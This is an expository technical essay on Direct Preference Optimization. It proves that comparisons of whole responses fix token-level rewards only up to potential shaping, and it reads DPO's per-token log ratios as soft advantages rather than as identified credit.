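# Why preferences between whole responses do not determine the credit of each token

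## Background: token choices, comparisons of responses and DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. A model trained with DPO yields a number for every token of a response (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Many researchers read that number as the credit or blame the token deserves.

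The judgements themselves don't include a number for each token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each comparison, a labeller read two summaries of a post and picked the better one, but didn't have to mark the word that made the other worse. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trained a model with DPO on this data and printed a summary with each token coloured by its number. A false salary they had planted in the text stood out. Although the model was trained on judgements about whole summaries, its numbers look very much like judgements about words.

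### Responses as paths in a tree

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt together with the tokens written so far (the prefix, for short) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response and $s_t$ for the prefix just before token $y_t$. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

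$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose someone asks when the museum closes, and the model can only answer "At five", "At six", "Around five" or "Around six". We assume every answer stops after two tokens, so we can ignore the end token. The prompt is the root of a tree. Two branches leave it, "At" and "Around", and two more branches leave each of those. Every complete answer is one path from the root to a tip. A real tree has the same form but is much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{225}$ possible responses of 48 tokens.

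Only one path leads to each prefix, because a prefix is the list of choices that produced it. In chess, by contrast, players can reach the same position through different orders of moves. In the museum tree, the word "five" appears once after "At" and once after "Around", and these are separate places in the tree with separate probabilities.

A token reward is a number $r(s_t, y_t)$ for choosing token $y_t$ at prefix $s_t$, and the total reward $R(x, y)$ is the sum of these numbers along the path:

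$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t)$$

"Five" can therefore receive different rewards after "At" and after "Around". Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the prefix determines the total reward accumulated up to that point. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same structure in reinforcement learning terms, as a decision process in which the states are prefixes, the actions are tokens, and the only transition is to append the chosen token.

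### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how the quality of two responses turns into a choice between them. DPO normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. The probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the logistic function of the difference in total reward:

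$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

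Christiano and colleagues also brought sums of small rewards into this model for modern deep learning. Their raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the researchers took a clip's reward to be the plain sum of the rewards of its steps. This assumes that the rater doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. If we apply the same assumption to text, a token's reward counts equally at the start and end of a response, and the token rewards affect the predicted choice only through their total.

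The model is an idealization. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. The logistic curve can account for much of this noise, but it implies that errors vanish as the gap in reward grows, which is doubtful for human raters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

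A high total reward is not a safe target on its own, because a model that pursued it without restraint could drift into text unlike anything the labellers had judged. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model from which the training starts. For each prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

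The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that $\pi$ itself produces. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

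This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. It shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this shift stronger. If one response has one more unit of reward than another, $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's odds in its favour by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

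Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over the whole tree. The trick in the 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues is to avoid having to. The equation for $\pi^*$, solved for the reward, reads

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Write $\lambda_\theta(y)$ for the log ratio of a whole response, $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

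$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\lambda_\theta(y_w) - \lambda_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Everything in it concerns whole responses. But the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

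Each term on the right is the DPO log ratio of one token. Suppose the reference model gives "At" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "five" 0.4, while the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratios are 0.047 for "At" and −0.029 for "five". Their sum, 0.018, equals the log ratio of the whole answer, which has a probability of 0.24 under the trained model and 0.20 under the reference model.

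Arithmetic alone lets us split a response's log ratio into token terms for any two language models with the same vocabulary, whether or not either was trained on preferences. The split is therefore no evidence that the individual terms mean anything. General guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) print the loss in this expanded form because software computes it that way.

The training rule does not pick out individual tokens either. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive each token's weight in the gradient of the DPO loss. Every token in the preferred response has the same positive weight, and every token in the rejected response has a negative weight of the same size. If a labeller prefers "At five" to "At six", the two terms for "At" cancel, leaving only the terms for "five" and "six". If the preferred answer is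 "Around five" and the rejected one is "At six", every token contributes, and this comparison alone does not show whether the labeller cared about the hedge "Around" or about the hour.

### Reading the terms as token rewards

The original derivation of DPO treated a response as a single choice. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss from token rewards and proposed that each token's log ratio is itself a token reward that the model has learned implicitly. They proved that, under the Bradley-Terry model, every token reward has a corresponding set of log ratios that predicts the same preferences. These log ratios differ from the original reward only by potential shaping, an adjustment that cancels along every complete path except for a constant that depends on the prompt. They identified the log ratios with an advantage, which is roughly how much a token changes the expected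 reward. They also claimed that a DPO model assigns credit to the right words, but supported this only with coloured examples, called the evidence qualitative and asked for a larger study.

The proposal caught on largely because training signals for language models are sparse. A verifier that checks a mathematical solution returns one score at the end, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this score does not show which tokens or reasoning steps contributed to the outcome. People can label the steps by hand, but this is expensive. Computing the log ratio requires only a pass through each of two models that the developer already has. *EP-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, therefore uses the log ratio to get a signal about the reasoning process without annotation. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) names DPO as a prominent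 example of turning pairwise preferences into token rewards.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) feeds the log ratios back into DPO, giving tokens with large ratios more weight in the loss. The largest gains in win rate over plain DPO were 9.8 points on one benchmark of response quality, AlpacaEval 2, and 12.2 on another, Arena-Hard, though the larger model's score on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, fell. These gains are a good reason to use the weighting, but they are weaker evidence about what the log ratios mean, because a weighting can improve training without matching what the labellers had in mind.

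Other uses depend much more directly on what the token scores mean. Zhao and colleagues remark that a single wrong token can flip a labeller's verdict, and scoring every token might make it possible to find that token without a second reader. Researchers also print the scores to inspect what a training method has taught a model. For example, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows the token rewards of a preferred and a rejected response to judge how precisely DPO and a modified version of it assign credit. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) more cautiously describes each term as the local deviation of the trained model from the reference model, which is correct whatever the labellers' reasons were.

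Zhao and colleagues concede that the token reward is not unique. They adopt the log ratio as a convention because anyone with the same two models will compute the same numbers. It is still an open question whether the comparisons determine these numbers rather than some other division of the same totals.

### What "identified" means

Statisticians and economists call a quantity "identified" if the assumed model, together with everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal, determines it uniquely (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*).

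Suppose we can measure only the sum of two unknown numbers, and the sum is 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, 10 and 0, or −5 and 15. If the measurements are noisy, a million of them will determine the sum to several decimal places but won't help distinguish 3 and 7 from 10 and 0. Only the sum is identified. A different kind of information, such as one measurement of the first number alone, would determine both numbers. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation because no estimator will converge on a quantity that the data cannot determine even in principle.

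Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often labellers prefer one response to another for the same prompt determines the difference in total reward between them. If they prefer one 73% of the time, the difference is about 1, because the logistic function takes each value only once. These preferences don't determine the level of the rewards, since adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by shifting their rewards to have a mean of zero.

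Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the problem for learned rewards in general. They call a reward partially identifiable when many reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, which is often the case. They add that this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy and every candidate reward leads to the same one. That agreement is not enough to identify which word in a response was at fault.

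The museum tree has six token rewards. Two are for "At" and "Around" at the root, and four are for "five" and "six" after each of those words. Comparisons determine only the differences between the total rewards of the four answers, and only three of those differences are independent. Even unlimited data would therefore give three equations for six unknowns.

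## What comparisons of whole responses determine

The museum tree has six unknowns but only three equations, so three of its numbers stay free. We can change them by moving credit from one token to the tokens that follow it, and no labeller's choice will reveal the difference.

### One set of preferences, two sets of token rewards

Take a prompt with four possible responses, each two tokens long. The first token is A or B, and the second is G or E. (Letters keep anyone's taste in prose out of the matter.) The total rewards are

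$$R(AG) = \ln 6 \approx 1.79, \quad R(AE) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69, \quad R(BG) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10, \quad R(BE) = 0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a labeller prefers one response to another are the ratio of the exponentials of their total rewards. For the four responses, these exponentials are 6, 2, 3 and 1. A labeller therefore prefers AG to AE with probability 6/(6+2) = 0.75, and AE to BG with probability 2/(2+3) = 0.40.

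Here are two ways to divide those totals among the tokens.

| Token | Token before it | (i) Spread over both tokens | (ii) All on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | none | 0 | 0 |
| G | A | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| E | A | 0 | 0.69 |
| G | B | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| E | B | 0 | 0 |

In column (i), AG adds up to 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79 and AE to 0.69 + 0 = 0.69. In column (ii), the sums are 0 + 1.79 and 0 + 0.69. The gap is 1.10 in both columns, so the logistic function gives the same probability, 0.75, that AG is preferred to AE. The two responses that start with B have the same entries in both columns. All six comparisons therefore have the same probabilities under both token rewards.

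In column (i), G is worth 1.10 more than E whatever came before, so this column may look more natural. Assuming that a token's reward never depends on earlier tokens would lead to column (i), up to a constant. But that is a poor assumption about language, because putting "not" before "good" changes what "good" contributes to the meaning.

Column (ii) also occurs in practice. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Rafailov and colleagues described it in 2024, developers apply the reward model's score only at the token that ends the response. The credit for A can also fall outside the range from 0 to 0.69. If A gets a reward of −5, and G and E after it get 6.79 and 5.69, the totals and preferences stay the same, but A now looks like the worst token in the tree. The log ratios of a DPO model that fits these preferences exactly divide the credit in yet another way.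 Their totals are all lower than the ones above by the same amount, $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in every comparison.

### Potential shaping

To get from column (i) to column (ii), we subtracted 0.69 from A and added 0.69 to each of the two tokens that can follow it. Every response that contains A also contains one of those two tokens, so the total for each response stayed the same.

The general form of this move uses a potential, which is any function Φ that gives a number to each prefix and zero to each finished response. Potential shaping adds to every token reward the change in potential that the token causes:

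$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix $s_t$ with the token $y_t$ appended. In the example, the potential is −0.69 at the prefix that ends in A and zero everywhere else. The new reward for A is 0.69 − 0.69 − 0 = 0, and the new reward for G after A is 1.10 + 0 + 0.69 = 1.79.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping for a different purpose, to give a learning agent extra rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Lecture slides on their paper, Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which extra rewards went wrong. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If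 the extra reward is a change in potential, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a full circle earns no extra reward because it ends at the potential where it began. Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping preserves the optimal policies.

For preferences we need only the sum of the shaping terms along a response. Each prefix in the middle of the response appears twice in that sum, once with a plus sign as the end of one step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next. Everything cancels except the two ends:

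$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = 0 - \Phi(x)$$

Potential shaping changes the total reward of every response to the prompt x by the same amount, −Φ(x), whatever the response's tokens or length, because the shaping terms telescope when summed. This amount cancels in the difference between the totals of any two responses to that prompt, so shaping leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

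The word "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes the analogy. It treats shaping as the gradient of the potential, like a force field where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. If we think of Φ as altitude, each token moves the response uphill or downhill, but all responses to a prompt start at the same height and end at sea level, so their net change in altitude is the same.

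### Why no other change goes unnoticed

When responses form a tree, potential shaping is the only change to token rewards that leaves all comparisons of whole responses unchanged. The proof has three steps.

Suppose two token rewards, $r$ and $r'$, predict the same preference probability for every pair of responses to a prompt $x$. The logistic function takes each value only once, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps between total rewards:

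$$R'(x,y) - R'(x,y') = R(x,y) - R(x,y')$$

Rearranging gives $R'(x,y) - R(x,y) = R'(x,y') - R(x,y')$, so the totals of the two token rewards differ by the same number $k$ for every response.

Let $d = r' - r$ be the difference at each token. For any prefix $s$, let $D(s)$ be the sum of these differences along the path from the prompt to $s$. Only one path leads to $s$, so $D(s)$ is well defined. It is zero at the prompt, where there are no tokens to add, and $k$ at every finished response, by the first step.

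Finally, set $\Phi(s) = D(s) - k$. This is zero at every finished response, as a potential has to be. Appending $y_t$ to $s_t$ raises the running sum by exactly $d(s_t, y_t)$, so

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = d(s_t, y_t) = r'(s_t, y_t) - r(s_t, y_t)$$

That is the definition of potential shaping, which completes the proof. Two token rewards therefore predict the same preferences between responses to a prompt exactly when they differ only by potential shaping. We call such rewards equivalent.

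Only one potential Φ turns $r$ into $r'$, because Φ is zero at a finished response and we can work out its other values backwards from there, one token at a time. Different potentials therefore give different token rewards, and there is one free number for every unfinished prefix, including the prompt. The tree with A and B has three free numbers, one at the prompt, one after A and one after B. The equations for the museum tree did not determine these three numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of exactly 48 tokens, there are more than $10^{220}$ free numbers.

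This proof relies partly on the tree structure of text. Two different paths never meet at a prefix, so each prefix can have its own potential. In chess, several paths can reach the same position, which can have a single potential only if the running sums along all of them agree. Jenner and colleagues prove, for environments of this kind too, that a reward is a pure shaping term exactly when its discounted sum is the same along all endless paths from a given start.

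The tree also makes it necessary for a potential to have the same value at every finished response. Otherwise, the running sum $D$ would itself be a valid potential, and shaping could turn any token reward into any other. The definition of equivalence that Rafailov and colleagues gave in 2024 omits this condition, but their theorem includes it by requiring the value function that serves as the potential to be zero at all terminal states.

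### The freedom within one response

If the total reward of a response is fixed, the credits of all its tokens except the last can take any values. For example, we can give the first token a credit of 7 and the second −40 by choosing the potential after the first token to produce the 7, then the potential after the second to produce the −40. We can continue this way until the last token. The potential is zero once the response is finished, so the last token's credit is whatever remains of the total.

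We can choose the number for each unfinished prefix independently, so we can do this for every response in the tree at once. A response normally finishes with a special end token that readers never see. Every visible token in such a response can therefore have any credit, because we can adjust the end token's credit to keep the response's total the same.

In the four-response example, G and E are the last tokens, so both lead to potential zero. After A, the reward for G therefore exceeds the reward for E by 1.10 in every equivalent token reward. The difference between the rewards for A and B varies. It is 0.69 in column (i), 0 in column (ii) and −5 in the version that makes A look terrible. If we add an end token after G and E, the difference between their rewards can vary too. Both can have a reward of zero if the end token has a reward of 1.79 after AG and 0.69 after AE. The difference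 of 1.10 is then fixed only between the whole responses.

Developers encounter this freedom when they use reward models on unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that steer a language model token by token with a reward model trained only on complete responses. Such a reward model will output a score for any prefix, and the change in score from one prefix to the next is a token reward. The scores of the unfinished prefixes are the free numbers counted above. The paper proves that training on complete responses allows these scores to take any value. In its extreme case, column (ii), the reward is zero for every token before the last. A language model steered by this reward chooses all of those tokens as it would without the reward.

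The proof shows only that arbitrary scores are possible. A neural network might well generalize sensibly from complete responses to partial ones. However, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) splits scores into token increments in the same way and finds that the outputs of standard reward models are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end of the response.

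Some researchers find it convenient that the reward can be divided among the tokens in many ways. *RED* (2024), a method for giving a language model denser rewards during training, notes that any redistribution is acceptable if its sum stays in the same equivalence class. This argument is sound if the goal is to keep the same optimal policy, but it gives no reason to read the redistributed numbers as each token's contribution.

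### The general theorems

Skalse and colleagues proved results of this type for a much wider class of problems, in which actions can have random outcomes and the same state can recur. Their Theorem 3.7 starts from richer data than comparisons: the exact total reward of every possible trajectory from an initial state. Even these totals determine the reward only up to potential shaping with a potential that is zero at the initial states, and they do not constrain the rewards for transitions that can never occur. For text, even a perfectly accurate mark for each response would not determine how to divide the credit among its tokens. If labellers reported that AG is worth exactly 1.79 and AE exactly 0.69, both columns of the table would still fit.

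Theorem 3.9, which covers comparisons, assumes logistic noise and unlimited data, so the exact probability of each choice is known. The proof compares every trajectory with one reference trajectory and uses the choice probability to calculate the difference in their total reward. Only the total reward of the reference trajectory remains unknown. The comparisons therefore determine the reward up to shaping by a potential that has the same value, $k$, at all initial states.

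In a language model, the initial states are the prompts. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows comparisons between trajectories with different initial states, so a labeller might have to compare a good answer about museum hours with a mediocre answer about tax. Such comparisons would reveal any difference in potential between the two prompts. DPO's training pairs always share a prompt, so Φ(x) can take a different value for each prompt.

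This free constant per prompt also appears in rewards for whole responses. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describe the resulting ambiguity as a well-known problem of under-specification. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward as identifiable only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. Both descriptions are correct for whole responses, but token rewards also have a free number at every unfinished prefix beyond the prompt.

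These theorems also differ from DPO in using discounting. Their trajectories go on forever, and each later reward is multiplied by another constant factor below 1, so the discounted potential shrinks toward zero. DPO has no discounting, but its responses end, and finished responses have zero potential, so the final potential vanishes there too. Strictly speaking, Theorem 3.9 therefore doesn't cover DPO, although the proof for the tree does. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a setting closer to text, with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and zero potential after the last step. It studies expert demonstrations instead of comparisons, but these also identify rewards only up to potential shaping, apart from changes to the rewards of actions the expert never takes.

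Writing the reward as $r(s_t, y_t)$, so that it depends only on the prefix and the next token, does not rule out any potentials. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend also on the state that an action leads to. Removing that dependence rules out some potentials in many environments with random outcomes. But appending a token to a prefix is deterministic, so the state and the action already fix the next state, and every potential remains available.

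### What the labellers' mistakes reveal

We can infer a gap of 1.10 from a preference of 75% only because labellers sometimes pick the worse response. A labeller who never did so would choose AG over AE every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 100, so their choices would provide less information about the rewards than those of a fallible labeller.

Theorem 3.11 in Skalse and colleagues shows that a noiseless ranking of trajectories stays the same under the shaping of Theorem 3.9, and also when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. They present this as a minimum, because in some environments further changes also preserve the ranking. The response tree is one such environment. An infallible labeller would rank its four responses AG, BG, AE, BE. Total rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1 and 0, so the ranking doesn't determine the scale or spacing of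 the rewards.

Inferring the size of a reward gap from how often people make mistakes requires knowing how those mistakes arise. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a preference of 75% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.25, instead of 1.10 with no random answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets a model learn how uncertain the reward of each response is. Multiplying all the rewards and standard deviations by the same number then leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the preferences don't determine the scale of the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fixing the noise in advance.

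None of these choices affects how credit is divided among tokens. Potential shaping cannot be detected from comparisons under any curve that turns rewards into choice probabilities, as long as the curve depends only on the total of each response's token rewards.

### Whether there is a true token reward to find

A sceptic could object that there are no token rewards to identify. A labeller who reads two summaries and picks one has not scored any words, just as a restaurant that sets a price for a whole menu has not set one for the soup.

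The answer depends on the task. An Atari game has a scoreboard, and each step earns a certain number of points. The framework in Skalse and colleagues assumes a true reward function of this kind, and comparisons of whole games would fail to recover a reward that exists. For ordinary judgements of text, the objection is largely right. A labeller may have rejected the summary because of a false salary, but that doesn't mean the labeller had a number in mind for every token, with the numbers adding up to a total.

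*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that any reward for a whole response can be written as a combination of token rewards. This is true, since the whole reward can always be assigned to the last token. But the paper then describes the token reward that DPO learns as marking the contribution of each token. That description requires one particular division of the reward to be the right one, and the assumption guarantees only that some division exists.

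The objection does not affect the theorem, because the proof concerns only which token rewards predict the same choices and does not assume that any of them is the true one. The objection does change what the free numbers mean. If there is a true token reward, they measure how much of it the comparisons leave undetermined, and if there isn't, they describe the ways to divide a total that has no correct division. Similarly, a restaurant's accountant may have good reasons to assign €9 of a set menu's price to the soup, but no customer's behaviour will show that €9 was correct.

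A formula that refers to a true token reward has no definite value until someone chooses how to divide a response's reward among its tokens. Zhao and colleagues, whose method weights tokens differently in the DPO loss, treat each log ratio as a token's true reward plus noise. They derive that the best weight is proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. In the four-response example, this formula gives A some weight if column (i) holds the true rewards and none if column (ii) does. Zhao and colleagues choose a division by adopting the log ratio.

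Some questions about individual words have answers even without a true token reward. One is whether labellers would have preferred AG to AE. This compares two whole responses, and replacing E with G raises the total reward by 1.10 however that reward is divided among the tokens. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues planted a false salary in a summary. Enough comparisons between that summary and the same summary with the true salary would determine how much the error lowers the total reward, but not how much of that reduction belongs to the salary and how much to the words after it.

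## What the DPO log ratio measures

Comparisons of whole responses leave one free number at every unfinished prefix, so they cannot determine how much credit A deserves in the four-response example. A trained DPO model still gives A a single log ratio, but this extra precision comes from the requirement that a language model's next-token probabilities add up to one, not from the labellers.

### One division from each class

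Write $\lambda(s,a) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$ for the log ratio of token $a$ at prefix $s$. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns it back into a ratio of two probabilities. If we average that ratio over the possible next tokens, weighting each by its probability under the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda(s,a)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 1$$

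Log ratios meet this normalization condition at every unfinished prefix, however the model was trained, but most token rewards do not. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives every token in the four-response example a probability of one half. In column (i) of the earlier table, which spread the credit over both tokens, G and E after A have rewards of 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are 3 and 1, which average 2. In column (ii), which put all the credit on the last token, the exponentials are 6 and 2, which average 4. Neither column meets the condition, which requires an average of 1.

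Every class of equivalent token rewards has exactly one member that meets the condition. To prove this, take any token reward $r$ from the class and look for a potential Φ that makes the shaped reward satisfy the condition. Write $sa$ for the prefix $s$ with the token $a$ appended. The requirement at $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \Phi(sa) - \Phi(s)}{\beta}\right) = 1$$

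Since Φ(s) is the same for every $a$, we can take it out of the sum and solve for it:

$$\Phi(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \Phi(sa)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only potentials one token further on. Since a potential is zero at every finished response, the formula gives exactly one value of Φ at each prefix, starting with the prefixes where the next token must be the last and working back one token at a time to the prompt. Exactly one potential therefore works, and because different potentials produce different token rewards, exactly one member of the class meets the condition. The proof assumes that responses have a maximum length, that the reference model gives every token nonzero probability, and that β and the reference model stay fixed.

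Rafailov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for whole responses in the original DPO paper. Two equivalent rewards differ by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. If both satisfy the condition that the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is 1, then $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must also be 1, so $f(x)$ is zero. They describe this restriction as the key insight behind DPO, because it excludes no class of rewards and makes the optimal model easy to compute. That is a good reason to adopt the condition, but it concerns computation rather than whether the condition assigns credit to the right words.

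### The change in prospects that a token causes

Reinforcement learning researchers call the potential in the proof the soft value and usually write it $V(s)$. Its formula is a form of the soft Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Applying the formula repeatedly until the response ends gives $V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(R/\beta)]$, where $R$ is the sum of the rewards still to come and the expectation is over the ways the reference model might finish the response.

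Now let a model choose tokens with probabilities

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

These add up to one because $V$ satisfies the formula. Multiplied along a complete response, the values telescope and leave $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(x,y) - V(x))/\beta}$. This is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, with $V(x)$ equal to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO. Taking logarithms gives the equation that Rafailov and colleagues derived in 2024:

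$$\lambda(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The right-hand side seems to depend on how $r$ divides the credit, but it does not. Add to $V(s)$ the rewards that the response has already collected on the way to $s$, and call the result the soft prefix value:

$$U(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The average is over complete responses that begin with $s$ and are continued by the reference model. The log ratio is $U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$, the change in soft prefix value that the token causes. We call this the token's soft advantage. It depends on the total rewards, the reference model and β, so two token reward functions that give every response the same total lead to the same log ratios.

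In the four-response example, the exponentials of the total rewards for AG, AE, BG and BE are 6, 2, 3 and 1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, their average is 3 at the prompt, 4 after A and 2 after B. The log ratio is therefore ln(4/3) = 0.29 for A and ln(2/3) = −0.41 for B. After A, it is ln(6/4) = 0.41 for G and ln(2/4) = −0.69 for E, and G and E happen to have the same log ratios after B. A DPO model that fits the preferences exactly writes A two thirds of the time, and after A it writes G three quarters of the time.

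### Theorem 1 and the original reward

Theorem 1 of Rafailov et al. (2024) states that, for a fixed reference model and a fixed positive β, log ratios can represent every class of token rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses.

The paper also describes the result more loosely, as showing that DPO can model any dense reward function ("dense" means that individual tokens receive rewards). But DPO does not necessarily recover the reward that produced the labels. Suppose column (i) is the true reward for one group of labellers and column (ii) is the true reward for another. Both groups make the same choices with the same frequencies, so with enough data DPO produces the same model from both. That model gives A a log ratio of 0.29, while the first group's reward for A is 0.69 and the second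 group's is 0. Theorem 1 holds in both cases because it guarantees only that the class has a representative among the log ratios.

Rafailov and colleagues add that DPO always fits the optimal advantage function of some reward, and that the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true one. Unlimited comparisons identify the soft advantage for a given β and reference model, because this advantage depends only on total rewards.

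### The free constant in the logits

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each result by their sum. If we add the same constant to every logit at a prefix, the constant cancels in the division and the probabilities stay the same.

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the logits as Q-values, with β as the sampling temperature. Here, a token's Q-value is its reward, plus β times the logarithm of its reference probability, plus the soft value of the next prefix. They prove that token reward functions on the tree of responses correspond one-to-one with sets of Q-values. The proof works backwards from the ends of the responses, where there is no future value.

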